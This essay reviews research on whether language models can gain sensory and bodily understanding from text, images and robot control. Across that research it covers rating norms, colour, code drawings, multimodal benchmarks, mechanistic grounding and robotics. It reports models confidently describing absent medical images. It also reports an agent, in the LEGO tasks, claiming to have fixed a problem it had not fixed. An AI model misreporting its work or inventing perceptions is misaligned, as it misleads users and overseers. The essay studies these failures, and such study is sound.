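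People born blind can still touch, hear, taste and move, so studying them can't show what a learner could get from language without any senses. Language models are more informative about that.

### Do models rate words as people do?

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on features such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete their meanings are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word names through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and by moving each of five parts of the body. For example, they might rate how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their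 torso.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had learned from text, and Xu and colleagues counted GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as trained on images too. All four models received nearly the same instructions as the human raters, and each rated the words four times. Because the models kept answering that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, the researchers changed the instructions to ask how much "human beings" experience each thing.

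GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for movements of the hand and arm. People also disagree with one another, perhaps more about some features than others, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. The table shows, for each model, the number of features on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

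| Model | Neither sensory nor motor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Separate features can miss how a word's features fit together, so the researchers also compared the distances between words. Suppose that someone rates the smell and taste of pasta as 4 and 5, of noodles as 3 and 5, and of roses as 4 and 0. On smell alone, pasta matches roses exactly. The distance between two words takes all the ratings into account:

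distance = √[(difference in smell)² + (difference in taste)² + …]

Pasta is now a distance of 1 from noodles and 5 from roses. Xu and colleagues used each person's ratings and each model's ratings to calculate the distances between words, then correlated the human distances with the model distances. They did this separately for the sensory features, the movement features and the remaining features.

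Overall, correlations fell from non-sensory features to sensory ones to movement, but neither company's models declined steadily. For the two GPT models, the correlation was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for non-sensory ones, then about 0.2 lower still for movement. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for sensory features, with no further drop for movement. Because the GPT models' correlation fell so little for sensory features, it is hard to say that sensory knowledge in general is missing from text.

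Movement was difficult for all four models. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may rarely describe their movements, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Few people would write that they used their torso to pick up a suitcase. If the cause is a lack of such descriptions, more detailed text could narrow the gap.

### What the ratings can't show

Xu and colleagues also tested whether training on images had made models more like people. For each feature, they measured how strongly people's ratings of it correlated with their ratings of sight. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features most closely tied to sight. This relationship explained about 70% of the variation in improvement across features. In the comparison of Gemini with PaLM, it explained about 26%.

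Those figures are weaker evidence for the value of images than they appear. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images, and the researchers couldn't examine the details because the companies kept them secret. Hauptman and colleagues even treat the GPT-4 they used as a text-only model. GPT-4 also caught up with people on taste, which pictures don't contain and which hardly correlates with sight in people's ratings. Xu and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a later model that performed about as well as GPT-4, as support for their conclusion. But DeepSeek-V3 is text-only, so a model can evidently reach GPT-4's level without images.

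Ratings also test only whether a model knows which senses people use, not whether it knows what they perceive with them. A person born blind can know that people see rainbows, and so give "rainbow" the highest rating for vision, without knowing what a rainbow looks like.

The comparison with individual people is also more lenient than it sounds. A model that predicts people's average answer can agree with a given person more closely than another person does, because averaging cancels out personal quirks. A model may therefore match the level of agreement between two people while knowing less than either of them.

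Finally, the two sets of human ratings came from different groups of people. The Glasgow raters came from a university community and averaged 22 years old, while the Lancaster raters were online workers who averaged 35. Xu and colleagues checked the models against other collections and mostly got similar results, so the difference in raters probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. The bigger limitation is that the GPT ratings date from May and June 2023, and current models are far more capable.

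### Recovering colors and directions from text

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, including Ellie Pavlick, looked for relations among colors in what language models had learned from text. Hauptman and colleagues summarize this line of work as showing that models trained only on text can reconstruct the similarities among colors, placing red closer to orange than to green.

In 2022, Roma Patel and Pavlick gave language models a small world written out as text, such as a grid with one marked square, and examples of what a word like "left" meant in it. They then tested the models on related words, such as "right", without giving examples of those words. Smaller models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, handled several of the new words correctly. They ran similar tests with colors written as numbers.

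This is relevant to Newman's problem, which is that a pattern of relations alone can fit many different worlds. A model that knows only how color words relate to one another can't tell which word goes with which light. Patel and Pavlick's result suggests that once something outside the text links a few words to lights, the relations learned from text can help link the others. The model still needs those few examples, so the result doesn't show that text alone is enough.

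*Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can estimate which colors people associate with words, including abstract words. *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias* (2025) repeated a human color-naming experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3. It attributes the models' color categories to a tendency towards efficient compression, meaning that a few words convey as much about color as possible. Human languages divide up colors in a similarly efficient way.

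### Drawing by writing code

A model that produces only text can draw by writing a program that draws the image. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, the version of GPT-4 without vision, and an older GPT model to write programs that draw shapes, objects and whole scenes.

Some of the models' drawings were surprisingly good, including a row of bicycles and a birthday boy with a cake in the shape of a car. The researchers scored each drawing by how highly CLIP, the picture-and-caption model, ranked the right caption. Its rankings agreed well with people's judgments. The drawings were less accurate for more complex subjects. They usually lacked texture and precise shapes, and objects that should have touched often didn't. The models also had trouble drawing digits.

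The models could improve a drawing without seeing it. Sharma and colleagues repeatedly gave a model its own code, told it that the code didn't represent the subject accurately and asked how it could do better. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5's drawings were nearly as good as GPT-4's first attempts. Revising improved the drawings more than generating 20 separate ones and keeping the best, so a first drawing can understate what a model has learned.

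Recognizing drawings was much harder. People drew objects and scenes on a screen, and software recorded their strokes as code. The models had to choose the right label for each drawing's code from five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-4 scored 23% on objects and 21% on scenes. The best result was GPT-3.5's 38% on scenes.

Sharma and colleagues point out that people who can draw something well can also recognize it. The models failed to do this, which suggests that they may have learned ways to draw things without a general grasp of how they look. Code on the internet often contains comments and names that explain what each part represents, but the recorded strokes had none. A model can write a circle and call it a wheel, but it needs spatial reasoning to find the wheel in a list of unlabeled strokes.

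The researchers then mixed about 80,000 drawings by the models to make 1.3 million images, and used these to train a neural network to turn pictures into useful lists of numbers. To test the network, they froze it and added one final layer, the only part trained on real photographs, to sort those lists into 1,000 categories.

| Images that trained the network | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
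| None | 4.4% |
| Simple patterns called "dead leaves" | 20.0% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
| Language models' drawings | 36.2% |
| Images from a large collection of graphics programs | 44.8% |
| Drawings and graphics programs together | 46.0% |
| Photographs of places | 55.6% |

The drawings clearly contained something useful for recognizing real objects. But the graphics programs did better, even though nobody wrote them to teach a computer what frogs or bicycles look like. General visual structure, such as edges and varied shapes, may therefore have helped as much as knowledge of particular things. Adding the drawings to the graphics programs raised the score by only about one percentage point.

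### Which kinds of text prepare a model to see?

Many multimodal models start as text-only models. Developers then add a vision encoder, a network that turns pictures into a form the language model can process. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked which text best prepares a model for this. They trained more than 100 language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then gave nearly all of them the same encoder and the same training on pictures. Differences in how well these models later answered questions about pictures should therefore come from the text.

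In one experiment, researchers trained 16 models with 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens of a single kind of text. The models that did best on questions about space, counting and visual puzzles were trained on text rich in reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic papers, or on text that describes how things look, such as writing about art and food.

The researchers then varied the proportions of reasoning text and text about the visual world, counting some text as both. More reasoning text kept improving the average score until it made up about 75% of the mixture. A small amount of text about the visual world was important, but more added little. The best mixture in a finer search had about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description.

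This result is surprising because one might expect descriptions of the visual world to be the best preparation for seeing it. Han and colleagues explain it by separating perception from reasoning. They found that identifying what is in a picture depended more on the vision encoder and later training on pictures, while drawing conclusions from the picture depended more on the text. The most useful text for perception was a broad collection of web pages, especially for small objects. The researchers suggest that such pages mention a wide variety of things, including ones that people often overlook.

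But the effects were small. In the search for the best mixture, average scores ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%. Each model was trained with the same random starting number, so it is hard to know how much of the difference was luck. A larger test gives somewhat better support. Two 7-billion-parameter models each learned from a trillion tokens, and the one with more reasoning text scored 38.6% on questions about pictures, compared with 37.3% for the other. It scored higher in all four groups of questions.

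Han and colleagues also argue that reasoning learned from text transfers directly to pictures. They asked models to explain their answers and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of text about code rose from none to all, the share of explanations judged logically sound rose from 4.5% to 9.5%, and their average length from about 8 words to 53. Length therefore increased much more than soundness, and more than 90% of the explanations were still judged unsound.

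Han and colleagues note that a language model can also use a question's wording to answer it without the picture. Training on better text might therefore improve the model's guesses as well as its use of what the encoder provides. Because every model had trained on pictures before the test, the study shows how text helps a model learn to interpret images but does not show whether a model trained only on text can already do so.

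### Are words only pointers to what people perceive?

In their September 2026 review, Xie and Alanwar offer an explanation of what text can and can't teach by comparing language to a codebook, a table that a sender and a receiver share so that a short code can stand for something long. The word "car" takes a few bytes, whereas a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand. The word works because the listener already knows what cars are like. It is like an entry number in the codebook, and each person's senses supply the entry's content.

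People differ in what they mean by the same word. In one study the review cites, common nouns such as "penguin" had between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people, and each person assumed others shared theirs.

On this view, a text-only model can learn which entries are similar and how they combine, but it has to infer their content from neighboring entries, and it loses whatever only perception could supply. This fits the studies of color similarity and blind people's knowledge of animals, which depends heavily on what kind of animal each one is. It also suggests why the drawings in Sharma and colleagues' study lacked texture. Engineers can compress a picture to a caption and a little extra data, then have a generative model redraw it. This works because the generative model has learned from pictures which details to fill in, whereas a text-only model has to fill them in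 from other text.

Much of what people perceive can still be learned, at least in part, from text. Text also contains measurements, color codes and drawing programs, which describe appearance more exactly than ordinary words do. GPT-4 could learn that an axolotl is pink without seeing one. Among the features of animals, blind and sighted people disagreed most about color, but a model that has read enough can memorize the colors of common animals. Text is less helpful for learning details that people seldom write down, such as how the torso moves when someone lifts a suitcase, and details that vary from one object to the next.

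An instrument could supply some of the information that text doesn't. A color meter could give a text-only model the color of the banana in front of it as three numbers, and the model could have learned from text which color names go with those numbers. It could then tell a ripe banana from a green one. On Chalmers's view, it might still have only part of the concept of yellow.

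## Whether cameras and robot bodies improve understanding

If a text-only model's understanding is limited because it has no senses, training it on images should improve its understanding, and giving it a body should improve it more. Researchers can test this because most leading models now learn from images, and some also control robots.

If a language model improved after being given a camera or a robot body, there would be at least three possible explanations. The pictures might help only as extra data, in which case more text might have helped just as much. They might also connect the model to the world, because what a camera records depends on what is in front of it. With a body, the benefit might come from acting and sensing the result, as it did for the blind users of the vibrating chair when they moved the camera themselves. To tell these explanations apart, a study has to change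 one of these factors while keeping the others the same.

### Do models trained on pictures know more about the senses?

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 models on more than 1,700 questions about what people perceive. All the questions were in words, so text-only and multimodal models could answer the same ones.

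In 349 of the questions, the researchers checked whether a model represented a word such as "small" as closer to "little" than to "big". These words covered sight, sound, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body, such as hunger. Guessing would score 50%. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, scored highest overall at 72.2%. VisualBERT, built from BERT by adding pictures, scored 64.2%. CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions, did best on words for sight (75.4%) but scored only 65.1% on the others. Spelling caused some errors. For example, models often put "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened".

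The other 1,400 questions were multiple choice and covered the five outer senses. One asked which fruit has the roughest skin, and another whether your elbows are higher than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Developers had built four of the multimodal models from text-only models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for both models in each pair.

| Text-only model and its multimodal version | Sight: text-only | Sight: multimodal | Other senses: text-only | Other senses: multimodal |
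|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-1.6 | 32.6 | 35.3 | 52.4 | 57.6 |
| Mistral-7B and LLaVA-1.6 | 31.4 | 35.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.9 | 41.7 | 73.1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2-72B and Qwen2-VL-72B | 52.8 | 54.5 | 86.3 | 87.5 |

The multimodal versions scored 2.3 percentage points higher on average. The gain was about 2.7 points for sight and 1.4 for the other senses, so pictures may have helped slightly more with sight. But Qwen-Max, a text-only model, had the best score on sight, 61.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score among the models, 69.0%, while people scored 86.0%.

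Yang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-Mini further on questions from the benchmark. The model's overall score rose from 58.2% to 79.3%, although the training added only text and no new sense.

| Subject of the questions | People | GPT-4o-Mini | GPT-4o-Mini after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight: properties of colors | 66.0 | 57.1 | 100.0 |
| Sight: colors in nature | 88.0 | 71.4 | 83.3 |
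| Sight: geometry | 89.0 | 42.9 | 71.4 |
| Sight: symbols | 93.0 | 37.2 | 65.1 |
| Sight: positions of the body | 90.0 | 47.8 | 65.2 |
| Sound | 88.0 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Touch | 88.0 | 80.0 | 95.0 |
| Taste | 86.0 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Smell | 90.0 | 72.2 | 83.3 |

This weakly favors more data as an explanation. The model scored 100% on colors, where people scored 66%, which suggests that it had partly learned what kind of answer the benchmark's writers preferred. Similar training didn't significantly improve the Qwen2 models.

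Nearly every model scored lowest on questions about sight, whereas Xu and colleagues had found that models' ratings were least like people's for movement. But many of these questions required the model to imagine a change, such as turning the number 7 by 45 degrees, and work out the result, such as which way the 7 then opens. Yang and colleagues accept that this takes more reasoning than picking the least bitter food. The low scores may therefore reflect poor spatial reasoning more than missing knowledge of how things look.

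Training on pictures adds both extra data and a connection to the world, so we can't separate their effects by comparing the four pairs. The comparisons show that neither helped much in these models, which date from 2024 or earlier and learned mainly from still pictures with text.

### Describing pictures that aren't there

A model can also accept pictures without making much use of them. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models 200 questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind developers often use in testing, most models did so 90–100% of the time. The researchers call this mirage reasoning.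 When they repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose patients from medical images they hadn't supplied, it often reported urgent conditions such as melanoma or a heart attack.

Asadi and colleagues then gave four models six well-known tests of visual understanding with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. The researchers also removed every question that GPT-5.1 or either of two Gemini models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of the questions in each of three tests. The table shows GPT-5.1's results on those tests, in percent.

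| Test | Expected from guessing | All questions, no images | All questions, with images | Remaining questions, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 20 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |

In the most extreme case, the researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

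A test that a model can pass without the image can't show that the model perceives anything. Suppose a test asks whether X-rays show pneumonia, and the answer is nearly always yes. A model that always answers "yes" will score about as well as one that examines every X-ray. The model's written reasoning doesn't establish whether it used the image either, because Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions of pictures a model was given and descriptions of pictures it wasn't given.

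Asadi and colleagues note that a model may use an image even when it could have guessed the answer. Their results on MMMU-Pro are good evidence that GPT-5.1 did use the images. It answered 67.1% of the remaining questions correctly, after getting all of them wrong without the images. If it had ignored the images, it should mostly have repeated its mistakes. On the microscope questions, it scored below chance, so there is little sign that the images helped.

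*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation for these differences. If the wording of the questions in the training data nearly determines the answers, a model that ignores the images makes almost as few errors as one that uses them. More data of the same kind won't change this. Across the paper's ten subject areas, images improved accuracy by about 1 to 77 percentage points. So adding images doesn't guarantee that a model is connected to the world, and it may use them well in one subject but hardly at all in another.

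### How words become tied to scenes inside a model

*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that researchers can't tell from an answer alone whether the model relied on the image. They can compare answers with and without the image, or examine what happens inside the model.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, did both with small models trained from scratch. Their main training data came from transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about the scene, such as "takes book from mother". The researchers gave each word one code when it appeared in a note and an unrelated code when someone said it. The model therefore had to learn that the two codes for "book" were related.

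To test this, they gave the model a note that a child had asked for a new book, followed by the spoken words "I love this". They then measured how strongly the model expected the spoken word "book" to come next, and repeated the measurement with "toy" in the note instead. Their measure was surprisal, which is lower when the model expects a word more:

surprisal = −log(probability of the word)

gain = surprisal with the wrong note − surprisal with the matching note

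If "book" has a probability of 20% after the matching note and 5% after the wrong one, the gain is log(0.20 / 0.05), or about 1.4. Wu and colleagues averaged the gain over 100 nouns and found that it grew during training. Early in training, the gain was larger for words whose two forms often occurred near each other. That relationship then weakened while the gain kept growing, so the model had apparently learned more than which words tend to occur together.

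Wu and colleagues next looked for the parts of the model responsible. An attention head is a component that carries information from one position in the text to another. Some heads in the middle of the network mainly carried information from the noun in the note to the position where the model predicts the next word. When the researchers switched off these heads, about seven on average, surprisal rose from 4.77 to 5.62, which roughly halves the typical probability of the right word. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left surprisal at 4.76. The heads therefore helped cause the prediction.

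The researchers got similar results with dialogues about photographs. They created the wrong scene by using an image generator to replace the object in the picture. The gain was smaller, but switching off the corresponding heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11.

This is better evidence of a connection than a higher test score. The same trained model received both the matching and the wrong scene, so its training data can't explain the difference between the two results.

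But the study's environment is very limited. In the main experiment, it is a note by a person who had already recognized the book. The model connected one symbol to another, and Wu and colleagues accept that the experiment can count as a study of "symbol binding" instead. The version with photographs is more convincing, because the network that processed them had learned from unlabeled images alone. Even so, the model could not move around the object, handle it or find out that it had made a mistake. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a link between a word and an image does not explain what makes either of them about a book.

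### The case for models of space and action

Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun think that AI needs to learn how things are arranged in space and what happens when something acts on them. LeCun and Jacob Browning had already argued that language carries only a small part of what people know. In *From Words to Worlds*, a 2025 essay, Li calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and argues that text alone can't capture spatial thinking. Her examples are drivers, who park by imagining the gap between the bumper and the curb, and James Watson and Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA by moving metal pieces until they fitted together.

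LeCun and Li both propose world models as the solution, but they define them differently. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), LeCun describes a world model as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". Li's definition also includes generating consistent three-dimensional scenes and accepting many kinds of input.

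*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, the company Li co-founded, starts from a loop. An agent's action changes the state of the world, which includes the position and speed of every object. The agent never has direct access to that state, so it uses partial observations, such as a camera image, to choose its next action.

Systems called world models produce different parts of this loop. A renderer produces images, a simulator produces the state, and a planner produces actions. Given a cup on a table, a renderer could show it from another angle, a simulator could predict what happens if something pushes it, and a planner could choose how to pick it up. A renderer's images can look right even if it has no accurate model of space. The essay's example is a generated city that looks flawless from above but fails when someone tries to drive through it.

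This is a plausible account of what captioned pictures leave out. But neither essay reports an experiment showing that a world model improves a language model's understanding. Li and LeCun also both founded companies to build world models. Li wrote in 2025 that leading multimodal models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. An agent can partly get around that weakness by measuring with code, as OpenRUA's agent did without any robot training. But World Labs admits that almost all impressive robot demonstrations were in tightly controlled laboratories, so planners haven't yet proved the case either.

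### Does acting and seeing the result help?

*Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 11 kinds of task. The agents controlled cameras, robot arms, laboratory equipment and household devices, and could use the results to choose their next step. However, many of the benchmark's tasks took place in simulators, and one used stored medical records.

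The table compares Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, which ranked best overall, with GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The scores are percentages, but they measure different things in different tasks.

| Task | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing a document | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| Scanning an object in three dimensions | 63.1 | 62.7 |
| Recognizing a partly hidden object | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| Finding answers in a 20-page document | 72.2 | 67.2 |
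| Diagnosing from health measurements over time | 63.3 | 44.8 |
| Running a smart home | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| Filming a product from all sides | 30.0 | 55.0 |
| Building with LEGO | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Carrying out biology experiments | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| Designing a working LEGO structure | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Playing tabletop games | 46.3 | 45.0 |

The agents often failed to use what they could see well. In the LEGO tasks, bricks overlapped instead of locking together, and the models missed errors of a few millimeters even with views from several sides. They didn't look more often at objects that were harder to see. In one case, the bricks supporting a structure had moved by about 7 cm. Opus 5 reported fixing the problem, then planned to put the next brick where the supports had been. But in another case, it noticed that it had accidentally lifted two bricks, checked from another viewpoint, lowered them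 and freed the gripper.

An agent therefore needs feedback, but it also has to know when to look again and when to abandon its earlier estimate. Dai and colleagues did not run the same tasks without feedback, however, so their scores don't show how much acting and seeing the result helped.

A smaller comparison in the medical task comes closer. GPT-5.6 Sol either chose which hours of a patient's measurements to see or received a fixed nine-hour period. Its first diagnosis was correct 56.7% of the time when it chose the hours and 53.3% when it didn't, probably a difference of one patient in 30. It also needed less data when it chose, 6.4 hours on average. But choosing what to look at is only part of acting, and the model's choices didn't change anything about the patient.

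### One model in many robot bodies

While Dai and colleagues used already trained models to control devices, Google DeepMind trains models on data from robots. Its paper *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that turns images and instructions into movements. With the same parameters, the model controlled a two-armed robot called ALOHA, a pair of Franka robot arms and a humanoid called Apollo.

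The researchers trained one version on data from a single robot and another on data from all three. A third version used all the data and a new training method, Motion Transfer, which is meant to find what the robots' movements have in common. They tested each robot on tasks that appeared only in another robot's training data.

Versions trained on a single robot did poorly. The humanoid had little data of its own and gained more from the other robots' data than from Motion Transfer. ALOHA already had plenty of data, so adding more did little without Motion Transfer. The comparison shows that both the amount of data and the way a model learns from it mattered. It can't show whether the model benefits from choosing actions and seeing what happens, because no version differed only in that respect.

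The results suggest that a robot skill doesn't have to depend on one particular body, much as human tool use doesn't depend on having hands.

Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2026, controls a humanoid's whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that a smaller version can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. The main model was more reliable with simple grippers than with humanlike hands. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports success rates of 74–90% for three groups of tasks with grippers. With a five-fingered hand, the model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

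Kanishka Rao, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks handling objects is hard because it requires understanding the world. Rao told Rogers in *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots* that a robot doing a backflip mainly has to understand its own body, while one making scrambled eggs also has to deal with everything it touches.

These tests measured what robots could do, not whether robot training improved the model's understanding of words. Gemini Robotics 1.5 provides clearer evidence that language helped with movement. The model made more progress on long tasks, such as sorting clothes by color, when it first wrote out the steps.

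To separate the effect of acting from the effect of data, researchers would need an experiment like Froese and Ortiz-Garin's, in which two people shared a sliding bar but only one of them moved it. One copy of a model could learn by controlling a robot, a second from recordings of everything the first did and sensed, and a third from written descriptions of the same events. If the first copy then understood words such as "slippery" or "heavy" better than the second, acting would be the likely reason, because both would have had the same data. If the second did better than the third, the advantage would come from information in the recordings that the descriptions left out.
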